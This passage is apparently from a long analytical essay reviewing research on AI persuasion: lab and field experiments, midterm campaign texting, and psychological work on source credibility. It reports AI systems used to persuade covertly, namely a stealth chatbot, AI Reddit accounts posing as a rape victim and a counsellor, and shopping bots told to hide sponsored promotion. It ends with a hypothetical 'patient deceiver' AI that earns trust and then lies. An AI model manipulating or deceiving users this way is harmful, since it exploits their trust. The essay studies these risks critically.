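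Initial disagreement doesn't seem to protect people from persuasion either. In the expert study, AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among listeners who started fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who started fairly favourable. People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of the difference. AI's lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among those who knew more).

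Lin and colleagues followed up with the American participants more than a month later and estimated in two ways how much of the effect remained. Measuring how much of each person's immediate change was still there gave about a third. Comparing the two groups directly, as in the original experiment, gave about a quarter, which was too small to distinguish from no effect, partly because fewer people were left in the study. The first method is more sensitive, but it also counts people who had changed their rating for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot said. Of the measures the researchers compared directly, only the share who would vote for Harris still differed between the groups, by 3 percentage points.

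### Conspiracy theories

A well-known experiment suggests that conspiracy beliefs resist evidence less than people thought. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed a theory they held with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence against their particular reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A drop of that size would take someone from 80% confidence to 64%.

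In June 2026, the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study, which it had published. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not screened participants as the article described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The three researchers reported that the corrected results match the original ones in direction, significance and approximate size, and *Science* was evaluating the correction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main finding will probably survive, though the exact percentages are provisional.

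The effect doesn't depend on a large stock of ready-made rebuttals. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two later experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. The chatbot could counter these beliefs within days of the events, when even investigators knew little. The expert study also cites newer work by Costello in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

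The two-month result looks much more durable than the political ones, perhaps because a conspiracy theory is a belief about what happened. A believer who learns that a key piece of evidence was faked has little reason to forget it, and may never hear a rebuttal. A view on tax or immigration also depends on what a person cares about, and people keep finding reasons in daily life to return to it. If this is right, the experiment is strong evidence about beliefs but only indirect evidence about preferences. The same treatment might change a want that rests on a false belief, but not a basic want.

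### How the changes fare on the four tests

Researchers have quite seriously applied the first of the four tests of a real change in a settled preference, which is whether the change lasts. AI's effects on political attitudes narrowly pass this test.

The second test is whether people act on the change when they have to give something up, and the experiments have applied it only at very low stakes. Signing a petition takes a few minutes and brings some unwanted email. The £1 donation came out of a bonus that people had received minutes earlier. People also took these actions immediately, and when the researchers repeated the donation test months later, they found no effect. None of these experiments asked anyone to give up a week's wages, leave an organisation or break with a friend for a view that an AI had given them.

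None of these studies applied the third test, which is whether people keep their new view after hearing a skilled argument for the old one. Over ten months, people will have come across some opposing arguments by chance, but anyone who returned to their old view may have forgotten the AI's case rather than heard it rebutted. The expert study hired 56 of the world's best debaters, but they competed with the AI to persuade different listeners of the same positions and never tried to reverse the AI's effect on people it had persuaded.

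The fourth test, whether people endorse the change once they know how it came about, also hasn't been run. A researcher could easily run it by telling listeners that their partner was an AI instructed to argue one side, showing them which of its claims were false, and asking for a third rating. In the expert study, people didn't know they were talking to a machine and could barely tell its false claims from its true ones, so the third rating might differ a good deal from the second.

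## Why effects shrink outside the experiment

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, before anyone tried to persuade them. Outside an experiment, even a skilled persuader can't influence someone who never opens the message. Simon considers getting people's attention harder than being persuasive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to see the messages, so it doesn't address whether people accept such outreach as legitimate.

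### Getting a hearing

Political scientists separate receiving a message from accepting it, a distinction that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take from John Zaller. In its simplest form:

average effect on everyone targeted = share who listen × average effect on those who listen

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 2% of them talk to its chatbot. If the chatbot moves those 2,000 people by 13 points, roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues found when participants were paid to talk, the average shift across all 100,000 is 0.26 points. A chatbot twice as persuasive would double that, but so would an opening line that got 4% of people to reply. Even a chatbot that moved everyone who talked to it from 0 to 100 would shift the average by only 2 points.

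The formula's accuracy depends on its second term. People who answer a political text may be loyal supporters whose views can't shift much further, or opponents who want to argue, and either group might not respond the way paid volunteers do.

Researchers at Yale tested the first term with a Facebook ad that offered people $1 to discuss politics with an AI. The ad reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them stayed for at least two exchanges. This account comes from Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) ("AI persuades by drowning you, not by understanding you"), a commentary on an August 2026 news feature in *Science*. The test is probably the real-world simulation that Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran for their 2025 framework.

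AI can still be useful to a campaign despite low uptake, because human canvassers and television advertisements lose most of their audience too. According to Simon, Chen's team estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The framework behind that estimate first appeared in May 2025, and newer models may do better. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though again among people taking part in a survey experiment. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

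### Eight weeks of quiet argument

A field experiment from November 2026 comes much closer to ordinary use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without announcing that it was doing so.
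- The second group used an unmodified chatbot and served as the comparison.
- The third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Kalla translates these into 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the three groups were about the same size, each had roughly 1,050 people, which makes an effect as small as 0.034 hard to distinguish from zero.

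One possible reason for the tenfold gap is that few users discussed economic policy with the chatbot. People ask chatbots about recipes, spreadsheets and rashes, and many could go eight weeks without mentioning the topic. If it came up with one user in ten, and the chatbot persuaded those users as much as an open conversation would have, the average effect across all users would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found.

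The chatbot's subtlety could explain the same figure. Even if the topic came up with nearly everyone, a chatbot that has to hide its purpose can't set out thirty claims in a row, and a passing remark about tariffs may not affect a person's opinion of trade policy. Timing might matter too, because the third group had its conversation at the end, while the effects of some of the first group's conversations would have had weeks to fade. Some people in the third group may also have answered to please the researcher.

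Another experiment could separate these explanations by adding a chatbot that argues openly whenever the topic arises. It would have the same opportunities to argue as the stealthy one, so any difference in their effects would come from subtlety. A third chatbot could argue subtly but steer conversations towards the policy, which would show the effect of more exposure.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force their users into openly persuasive conversations. A company that wanted to turn its users against a policy would struggle to expose them to enough persuasion while keeping it subtle. The more often its chatbot raised the policy and the harder it argued, the more users would notice, and some would leave.

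The result is mostly reassuring about Sam Altman's worry that one model could subtly convince everyone, but it doesn't fully answer it. If 100 million people used the same chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point would mean a million changed answers. The experiment also covered only one policy and lasted eight weeks, while someone might come to trust an adviser over years.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

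Outside controlled experiments, a growing number of American campaigns are using chatbots to text voters before the November 2026 elections, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One of them is the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and called the decision to use chatbots probably the most complicated of his campaign.

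In one campaign Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Wisconsin Public Radio reported a similar effort in a state Supreme Court race, where the group Defend Our Courts sent undecided voters texts from a "virtual assistant" supporting Chris Taylor. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), a partner at the texting firm Vector Political gives the firm's totals for roughly the first half of the year.

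| Invitation | Sent | Taken up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook advertisement offering $1 to talk politics with an AI | To 8,000 people | 73 conversations | 0.9% |
| Texts supporting Chris Taylor | To over 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts | 2.5 million messages | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations | About 1% |

The same partner told KERA News that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both of his figures could be right if campaigns text each person several times, or if many of the responses are requests to stop.

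Effects shrink partly because campaigns reach voters by text. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* explains that voters have had so many campaign texts that they tune them out, and that Apple and other companies now filter some of them out of the main inbox. Texting also removes some of what makes AI persuasive. In the expert study, AI's lead over coached debaters vanished when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Convos, the firm behind the Wisconsin chatbot, advises campaigns to have their bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Such a bot still answers within 30 seconds, but its messages lose most of the length they could otherwise have.

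Human campaigners have trouble changing votes too. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an analysis of 49 field experiments on American general elections, covering home visits, phone calls, mail and advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Campaigns did persuade people when they contacted them long before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded. Campaigns also had an effect in unusual races where a candidate had taken an unpopular position and the other side had worked hard to find voters who would care about it.

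An AI that beats a canvasser in an experiment is beating someone whose own effect largely disappears in a general election. Because human canvassers do no better, a defect specific to AI is not enough to explain its weak showing in the midterms.

### The missing influence

Tadepalli argues more broadly that if every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible, and he can't find them. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If those ads had changed many minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key contests.

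He finds the same pattern in foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT described five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* describes a similar pattern in 2026. The network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles.

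Tadepalli argues that effects shrink because experiments test persuasion under the easiest conditions, where people volunteer their attention and treat the AI as a trusted source. He also suspects that anyone willing to take part doesn't hold their beliefs very strongly. That is doubtful, since strong opponents of legalising psychedelics took part in the Massachusetts experiment and moved 15 points.

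Linch (2026), a researcher at Forethought, reached a similar view a month earlier in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. Linch accepts that AI beats experts in short typed conversations but places its overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Linch gives more weight to a general impression that AI has little influence in the world than to the experiments. The ranking also depends on a very broad definition of persuasion, which includes capturing attention, building relationships, deceiving people and founding ideologies. An AI could argue better than any debater and still be bad at these things, so the ranking doesn't contradict the expert study.

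The election evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the $187 million, which CNA says was up from about $50,000 in 2024, bought videos and doctored images. One showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, and many of the other advertisements were too absurd to believe. Their failure is evidence about using AI to make advertisements cheaply, but hardly any evidence about a chatbot that answers a voter's questions. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, either.

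The polls would not have detected a modest success by the chatbots. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1.7% reply, and one in ten of those changes their vote. That is 1,700 votes, or 0.17% of the people it texted, which is too small a change to detect in a poll with a four-point error. The midterms are evidence against the idea that campaigns already have a tool that can "one-shot" large numbers of voters, but we can't tell from them whether AI had a small effect or none.

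The published cases of covert operations are only the ones somebody caught. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed and that people who have been targeted have an incentive to keep quiet about it. Still, an operation that changed millions of minds would probably have shown up in opinion surveys as a shift nobody could explain. An operation aimed at a few hundred people, or at one person, could more plausibly have succeeded without being noticed.

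Adoption is also very recent. Convos launched in 2025 and worked with 10 campaigns that year. It hoped for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024 and concerns much weaker models. A year or two of clumsy use is a poor guide to what skilled use would do, though Tadepalli and Linch have good grounds for saying that AI has not yet visibly moved public opinion.

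If attention is the main obstacle, AI should have much larger effects wherever people are already listening. Two studies suggest that it does.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Posters on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView want to hear objections, so a persuader there doesn't have to work to get their attention. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the forum from accounts that passed as human. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes their method. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies, another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and the account published it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes, to look natural.

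Posters on the forum award a delta to a comment that changes their view. They gave one to 17% of the comments the AI wrote from the post alone, and to 18% when it also had the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The rate was 9% for a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas, and 3% for ordinary human comments. Only about 2% of the forum's experienced persuaders had a higher success rate than the AI with personal details.

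The comparison with humans is loose. The researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment but not to a human one, and they dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they had since disappeared. A poster who awards a delta is also only saying that their view has changed in some respect, and more than four in five posters didn't award one.

The study had serious ethical failings. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part in an experiment or have an AI profile them. Linch recounts that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers wrote that one of them had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, which makes the invented identities harder to excuse. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. According to *How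 Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the accounts' tactics, the researchers' names have never become public.

Lying about who is speaking is manipulation, so the 18% doesn't measure what honest argument achieves. Linch argues that the dishonesty nevertheless makes the study more realistic than most, because an AI used for illegitimate ends would also lie. The study also supports the worry about unseen influence, since the researchers report that no user raised a suspicion in four months that an AI had written the comments.

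### Shopping with a biased assistant

Shoppers are even more open to an AI's influence, because they come wanting a recommendation. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites figures that put the share of American consumers already using generative AI to research and compare products at 30% to 45%. In its experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep from a real Kindle catalogue. A computer had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have taken a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

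| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked higher by a search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

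The last column shows what share of the books each person identified as promoted actually were. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Placement alone had little effect. Persuasion led to nearly three times the search engine's rate, and the five AI models in the study did about equally well. The warning and labels lowered the rate by less than 6 points, which could be due to chance, so knowing that an assistant has a sponsor seems to offer little protection.

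These results also help explain the puzzle in Kalla's experiment. Compared with the search engine, the chatbot told to persuade added 39 points and the one told to hide its persuasion added 18, so concealment cut the effect by about half. If concealment cut the effect of political conversation by the same proportion, the open conversation's 0.36 standard deviations would fall to about 0.17. That is still five times the effect of eight weeks of quiet argument, so rare exposure and fading would have to account for a good deal of the gap. This is only a rough guide, because books and economic policy are very different.

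The choice of book was also easy to influence. When Salvi and colleagues offered people $1 instead of the book they had chosen, 61% to 70% took the money, depending on the group, so most evidently had little at stake. Steering a reader from one thriller to another is also a much smaller change than altering what that reader wants out of life.

The researchers then told everyone which books had been sponsored and offered the dollar again. This comes close to the fourth test of a real change, whether people endorse their choice once they know how it came about. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, compared with about 1 point in the search group. About one in seven people who had kept a book after being persuaded now gave it up. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people largely stood by their choices.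 But the alternative was a dollar, and someone who resented being steered might still prefer a free book. Letting people swap their book for any other in the catalogue would have been a better test of whether they still wanted the one the chatbot had persuaded them to choose.

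## Does it matter who is speaking?

The shoppers who followed a persuasive chatbot were only choosing a free book. For bigger decisions, most people would sooner listen to a friend, a doctor or someone else they respect. Sceptics about superhuman persuasion can build an argument on this:

1. On matters people care about, what moves them is mainly who is speaking. They follow speakers who have standing, meaning status, reputation or office in the listener's eyes, and speakers who have a personal tie to them.
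2. Intelligence gives a speaker neither standing nor ties.
3. So a very intelligent AI need not be very persuasive.

A sceptic can agree that an AI finds better words than any human and still think that persuasion depends mainly on the speaker's standing and ties to the listener. Lyndon Johnson was famous for talking senators round, but he also led the Senate and had favours to trade. If standing and ties only help, however, an AI could make up for lacking them with better evidence, or with more of it.

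### Stephen Hawking's cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski illustrated the argument in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). Suppose Stephen Hawking wants his cat to get into its carrier. He can model the cat's behaviour and think up ways to persuade it, but if the cat doesn't want to go in, his greater intelligence won't help. Cegłowski picked Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, because an AI would start out without a body and would have to talk people into doing things for it. He added that an AI far above our level might be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

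In *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that humans are easier to persuade than cats because they are more social and often act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning. MIRI adds that an AI with an internet connection could also hire someone to put a cat in a carrier.

Hiring someone relies on an incentive, so it isn't evidence that words are enough. But MIRI is right about the cat. Hawking can't tell it that the vet will cure its bad tooth because they share no language, and that matters more than the difference in intelligence. Cegłowski's worry that an AI might fail to understand people is also less convincing now that AI can out-argue champion debaters. His example might have been stronger if it had included a neighbour who has fed the cat every morning for years. The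 cat might well follow the neighbour into the carrier, even if the neighbour isn't clever.

Elsewhere in the talk, Cegłowski goes further and argues that you should give weight to who is speaking even when you can't fault their case. He imagines people in funny robes who come to your door and spend an hour convincing you that a UFO will arrive in two years. They live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience suggests that they are a cult. He cites the writer Scott Alexander, who noticed as a young man that each crank history he read convinced him completely, and so did each rebuttal. Alexander concluded that his feeling of being convinced was poor evidence that an argument was right.

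MIRI disagrees, arguing that once you have heard someone's arguments, you no longer need to put much weight on whether they looked like a crank. This is good advice for a listener who can judge the arguments, but if Marta, the farmer, can't check the well records herself, the speaker's reputation may be the best evidence she has.

A speaker's skill can make him less persuasive to a careful listener. Suppose a human advocate can make a convincing case for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Hearing a convincing case from him triples the odds that the claim is true. If an AI can make a convincing case for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones, hearing one raises the odds by only about 4%. Careful listeners who knew this would ignore the AI's eloquence and respond only to evidence they could check. Few real listeners seem to be this careful, since people in the experiments could barely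 tell an AI's false claims from its true ones.

### The same words from different people

Psychologists have been testing how a speaker's reputation affects persuasion since the 1940s. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read identical articles attributed to different sources. One article argued that a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students thought it came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across all topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's position was about 23% when they trusted the source and 7% when they didn't.

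Students accepted the message more readily at first when it came from a trusted source, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement had fallen among those who had read a trusted source and risen among those who had read a distrusted one, as if they remembered the argument but had forgotten who made it.

Later studies mostly find that credible sources persuade better, but the advantage depends on how much the listener cares about the issue. In a 1981 experiment, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a difficult final exam, either the next year or in ten years. Students who would have graduated before the exam began were influenced mainly by whether the proposal came from a national education commission or a high-school class. The quality of the arguments mattered more for students who might have to take the exam.

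This is a problem for the sceptic, whose argument is about matters people care about. In the exam study, the speaker's standing served mainly as a substitute for thinking, and people with a stake in the question were more willing to think. Standing should matter more when people care a great deal but can't judge the arguments, as when a patient has to choose between two treatments.

### What Milgram's volunteers did

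Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the most famous evidence that a speaker's standing can influence what people do. Volunteers thought they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter in a lab coat told them to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was an accomplice and received no shocks, but the volunteers could hear him pounding on the wall. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

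Milgram then varied who gave the orders and from where. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about one in five volunteers went up to the strongest shock. Some of the others gave the weakest shock while telling him that they were raising the voltage. When a man who appeared to be another volunteer proposed raising the voltage, 4 of 20 went up to the strongest shock. In a run-down office with no visible link to Yale, just under half did. Nobody gave the strongest shock when two experimenters gave contradictory orders.

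The instructions were much the same each time, so these differences show how strongly behaviour can depend on the speaker's presence and legitimacy. But many of the volunteers sweated, argued and asked to stop even as they complied, and there is no sign that they came to want the man to suffer. The men who lied over the telephone show how quickly compliance can fail when nobody is watching.

Later critics have questioned how much the volunteers obeyed, and why. Gina Perry, a psychologist who went through Milgram's archive, found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed reluctant volunteers harder than the published accounts suggest. Many volunteers also suspected that the shocks were fake. In 2020, she and her colleagues used Milgram's unpublished data to report that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop.

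The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think that many of Milgram's volunteers continued because they believed in the research. As evidence, they point to the experimenter's scripted replies to volunteers who hesitated. Saying that the experiment required them to continue often worked. Saying "you have no other choice, you must go on" usually didn't, and in Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication, nobody who heard that line continued. If Haslam and Reicher are right, Yale's standing worked partly by convincing people that they were serving a cause they already valued. That is closer to persuasion than to giving orders, and it suggests that a speaker with impressive credentials but no shared cause would get much less obedience.

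Even an authority whom people accept loses much of its influence when it isn't physically present, as Milgram found when the experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in the room. An AI that gives orders through a screen is more like the experimenter on the telephone, so Milgram's results support the sceptic on this point.

### Converts and their friends

Religious conversion is a better test of whether a settled preference can change than Milgram's experiments, because converts may give up money, careers and old friends for years. In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark watched a small group of followers of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon look for recruits around San Francisco. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they reported that people joined when their attachments to members came to outweigh their attachments to outsiders. Stark later recalled that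 some people admired the group's doctrine but never joined, because they had close ties to people who disapproved. Several who did join had at first found their new friends' beliefs rather odd. After converting, they tended to say that the doctrine had attracted them.

In 1980, Stark and William Sims Bainbridge measured the importance of personal ties using records from Mormon missionaries in Washington State. When the missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, about one call in 1,000 led to a conversion. When they first met someone in the home of that person's Mormon friend or relative, about half converted.

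The friend can't account for all of this 500-fold difference. Most people who answer the door to a missionary close it again, whereas everyone in the friend's living room has agreed to listen. Suppose one call in 50 leads to a proper conversation, and 5% of those conversations end in conversion. That gives the missionaries' rate of one in 1,000. Among people who listen, the conversion rate would then be 5% without the friend and 50% with the friend. Part of this tenfold difference is also due to selection, because Mormons presumably invite the friends who have shown some interest.

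Selection probably doesn't explain everything either. Lofland and Stark saw friendship come before belief in people who had started out doubtful, which is hard to explain if members were only finding people who already agreed. But nobody assigned these friendships at random, and someone who keeps going to dinner with a small sect may have been unusually open to it from the start. Someone who refuses to join might also lose their new friends, so part of what looks like persuasion may be the incentive to keep them.

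Researchers can separate these effects better when they control who receives a message. Before the 2018 American midterms, people used an app called Outvote to text friends urging them to vote. Its makers randomised part of how the app worked, so Aaron Schein and his colleagues could estimate the effect of the messages separately from the tendency of politically active people to have politically active friends. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that relationships can make such messages unusually effective.

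That is better evidence than the missionaries' records that a social tie has an effect of its own. But the study measured turnout, and most people who vote after a friend's reminder probably had nothing against voting. The friend got them to act on a preference they already had, much as the petition chatbots did. To test whether ties change preferences, researchers could have friends and strangers make the same argument to people who disagree with it, choosing at random who hears it from a friend and who from a stranger.

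### An AI that nobody knows

AI persuaded listeners better than expert strangers did, though it had no special status with the listeners or personal connection to them. So people don't need to know or admire a speaker to be persuaded, at least on policies they have no strong views about. The human experts had no special status either, because the listeners didn't know they were talking to debating champions.

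A more personal approach did not close the gap between human persuaders and AI. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over these persuaders was 6.0 points, about the same as its lead over the rest. But the persuaders had only about 15 minutes of typed conversation in which to build rapport, and the researchers warn that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

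No study seems to have compared AI with people's own friends, doctors or priests, so it is possible that AI is more persuasive than any stranger but less persuasive than a friend or relative.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people discount a message because a machine wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Messages with the AI label raised it by 1.0 point less than those with the human label, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, and by no less than those with no label.

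A large penalty for being a machine is therefore unlikely, at least for messages of this kind, though a small one is possible. When Gallegos and colleagues left out people who hadn't believed the label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Older readers reacted about 3 points more negatively to the AI label. The experiment used policies on which few people had firm views. Both labels also claimed expertise, so the results don't show how either speaker would do against one who claimed none.

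Other studies found that people respond less favourably to messages attributed to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI than from a human, especially an expert. In another, people liked vaccine messages less if they thought the messages came from an AI rather than a body such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. These results don't necessarily contradict the policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, which measured changes in people's views, because people can rate a message as unpersuasive and still be moved by it.

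What people believe about an AI's motives seems to matter more than the fact that it is an AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that people found a language model less persuasive if they had come to see it as politically biased. The stronger of two treatments lowered their rating of its persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations but their trust in AI chatbots generally by only 0.10, so they mostly discounted that model rather than chatbots as a whole. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a general warning beforehand gave people some protection against an AI that tried to change their views. A warning gives people a reason to distrust the AI, which a label reading "AI-generated" does not.

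One experiment set an AI's arguments against the advice of experts, though the experts were fictional. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. A panel of experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, chatted with an AI assistant that presented counterarguments, and then decided again. In every version of the experiment, most of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat.

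This suggests that attributing a recommendation to experts does little to keep people from being talked out of it. But the panel had no chance to reply, while the assistant answered questions and spoke last. The participants also had no stake in the imaginary city. A fairer test would give a human engineer the same chance to talk with them, and would concern a flood barrier they might one day need.

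### Earning trust by being right

People often gain standing by being right, and a more intelligent adviser should be right more often. Marta listens to the retired hydrologist partly because his past forecasts about her wells came true. This is a reason to doubt the sceptic's further claim that intelligence can't supply standing.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can gain influence in this way. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four discussions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each discussion.

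| Adviser and conditions | Persuaded in the fifth discussion after a perfect record | After a poor record |
|---|---|---|
| AI, participants unsure, answers shown | 95% | 61% |
| AI, participants unsure, answers not shown | 90% | 89% |
| AI, participants confident and right, answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| AI, participants confident and right, answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| AI, participants confident, answers shown | 90% | 55% |
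| Human, participants confident, answers shown | 51% | 45% |

In the first four rows, an adviser with a poor record had been wrong every time, and in the last two it had been right half the time. The results in the first two rows are less dramatic than they look, because people were so unsure about those questions that about 40% would have switched by chance.

When participants could see the answers, a good record made the AI much more persuasive. After being right four times in a row, it talked 67% of people out of correct answers that they had held with about 95% confidence. When participants couldn't see the answers, they had no good way to tell a reliable AI from one that had misled them four times in a row, and the researchers could not detect that a poor record made the AI any less persuasive.

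The human advisers gained little from a good record. They were other participants arguing for positions the researchers had assigned, often against their own answers, and they may not have known enough to benefit from arguing for the right answer. The result doesn't show that people in general trust reliable humans less than reliable machines. It does weaken the idea that listeners trust an adviser less because it is an AI, since 94% of those who had talked to an AI recognised that it was one.

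In Jones and colleagues' study, the AI won 83% of its first disagreements, before it had any record, though the researchers had expected people to start out wary and trust it more as it proved itself. Its errors seem to have lowered trust more than its successes raised it. In the planned comparison, a perfect record raised the AI's success only from 83% to 90%, which could be chance. An unplanned comparison that accounted for whether the AI was arguing for true or false answers showed a rise from 74% to 90%. Either way, people can place considerable trust in an AI they have never used, presumably because they have heard about or used others like it.

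### The trusted adviser

Some people who worry about AI persuasion expect an AI to gain influence by being useful, and think its eloquence will hardly matter.

Marta starts asking an AI about feed prices and frost. At first she checks its answers, but checking takes time and they keep turning out to be right, so after a year she stops. Her neighbours use the same AI, and those who check everything fall behind. Once, she ignores its warning about a loan and regrets it. Then it tells her that the river will flood and she should sell the farm. If this is a lie, it sounds just like the surprising things it told her before, which were true.

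Her trust need not be foolish. Suppose that at the beginning she thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI is honest and competent, a 38% chance that it is honest but mediocre, and a 2% chance that it is a patient deceiver. A competent AI gets 98% of questions right and a mediocre one 70%. The deceiver answers exactly like the competent one until it has something to gain from a lie. Here is what she should think after it has been right 20 times in a row:

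| Kind of adviser | Before | Chance of 20 right answers | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 60% | 67% | 96.7% |
| Honest but mediocre | 38% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| Patient deceiver | 2% | 67% | 3.2% |

The AI's track record has practically ruled out a mediocre adviser. But it doesn't show whether the AI is honest or a patient deceiver, and it has even made the deceiver slightly more likely. If the AI now says that a flood is coming, that statement should raise her estimate of the danger as much as thirty years of well records would, from 30% to 89%, which is well above the 56% at which she sells.

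This is compatible with the limit on persuading a careful listener, which applies on average, because Marta thinks the AI is very unlikely to be a deceiver. If it is one, this particular lie will work every time. She could protect herself by asking what the AI's owner would gain from a sale, which she can't learn from a record of correct answers.

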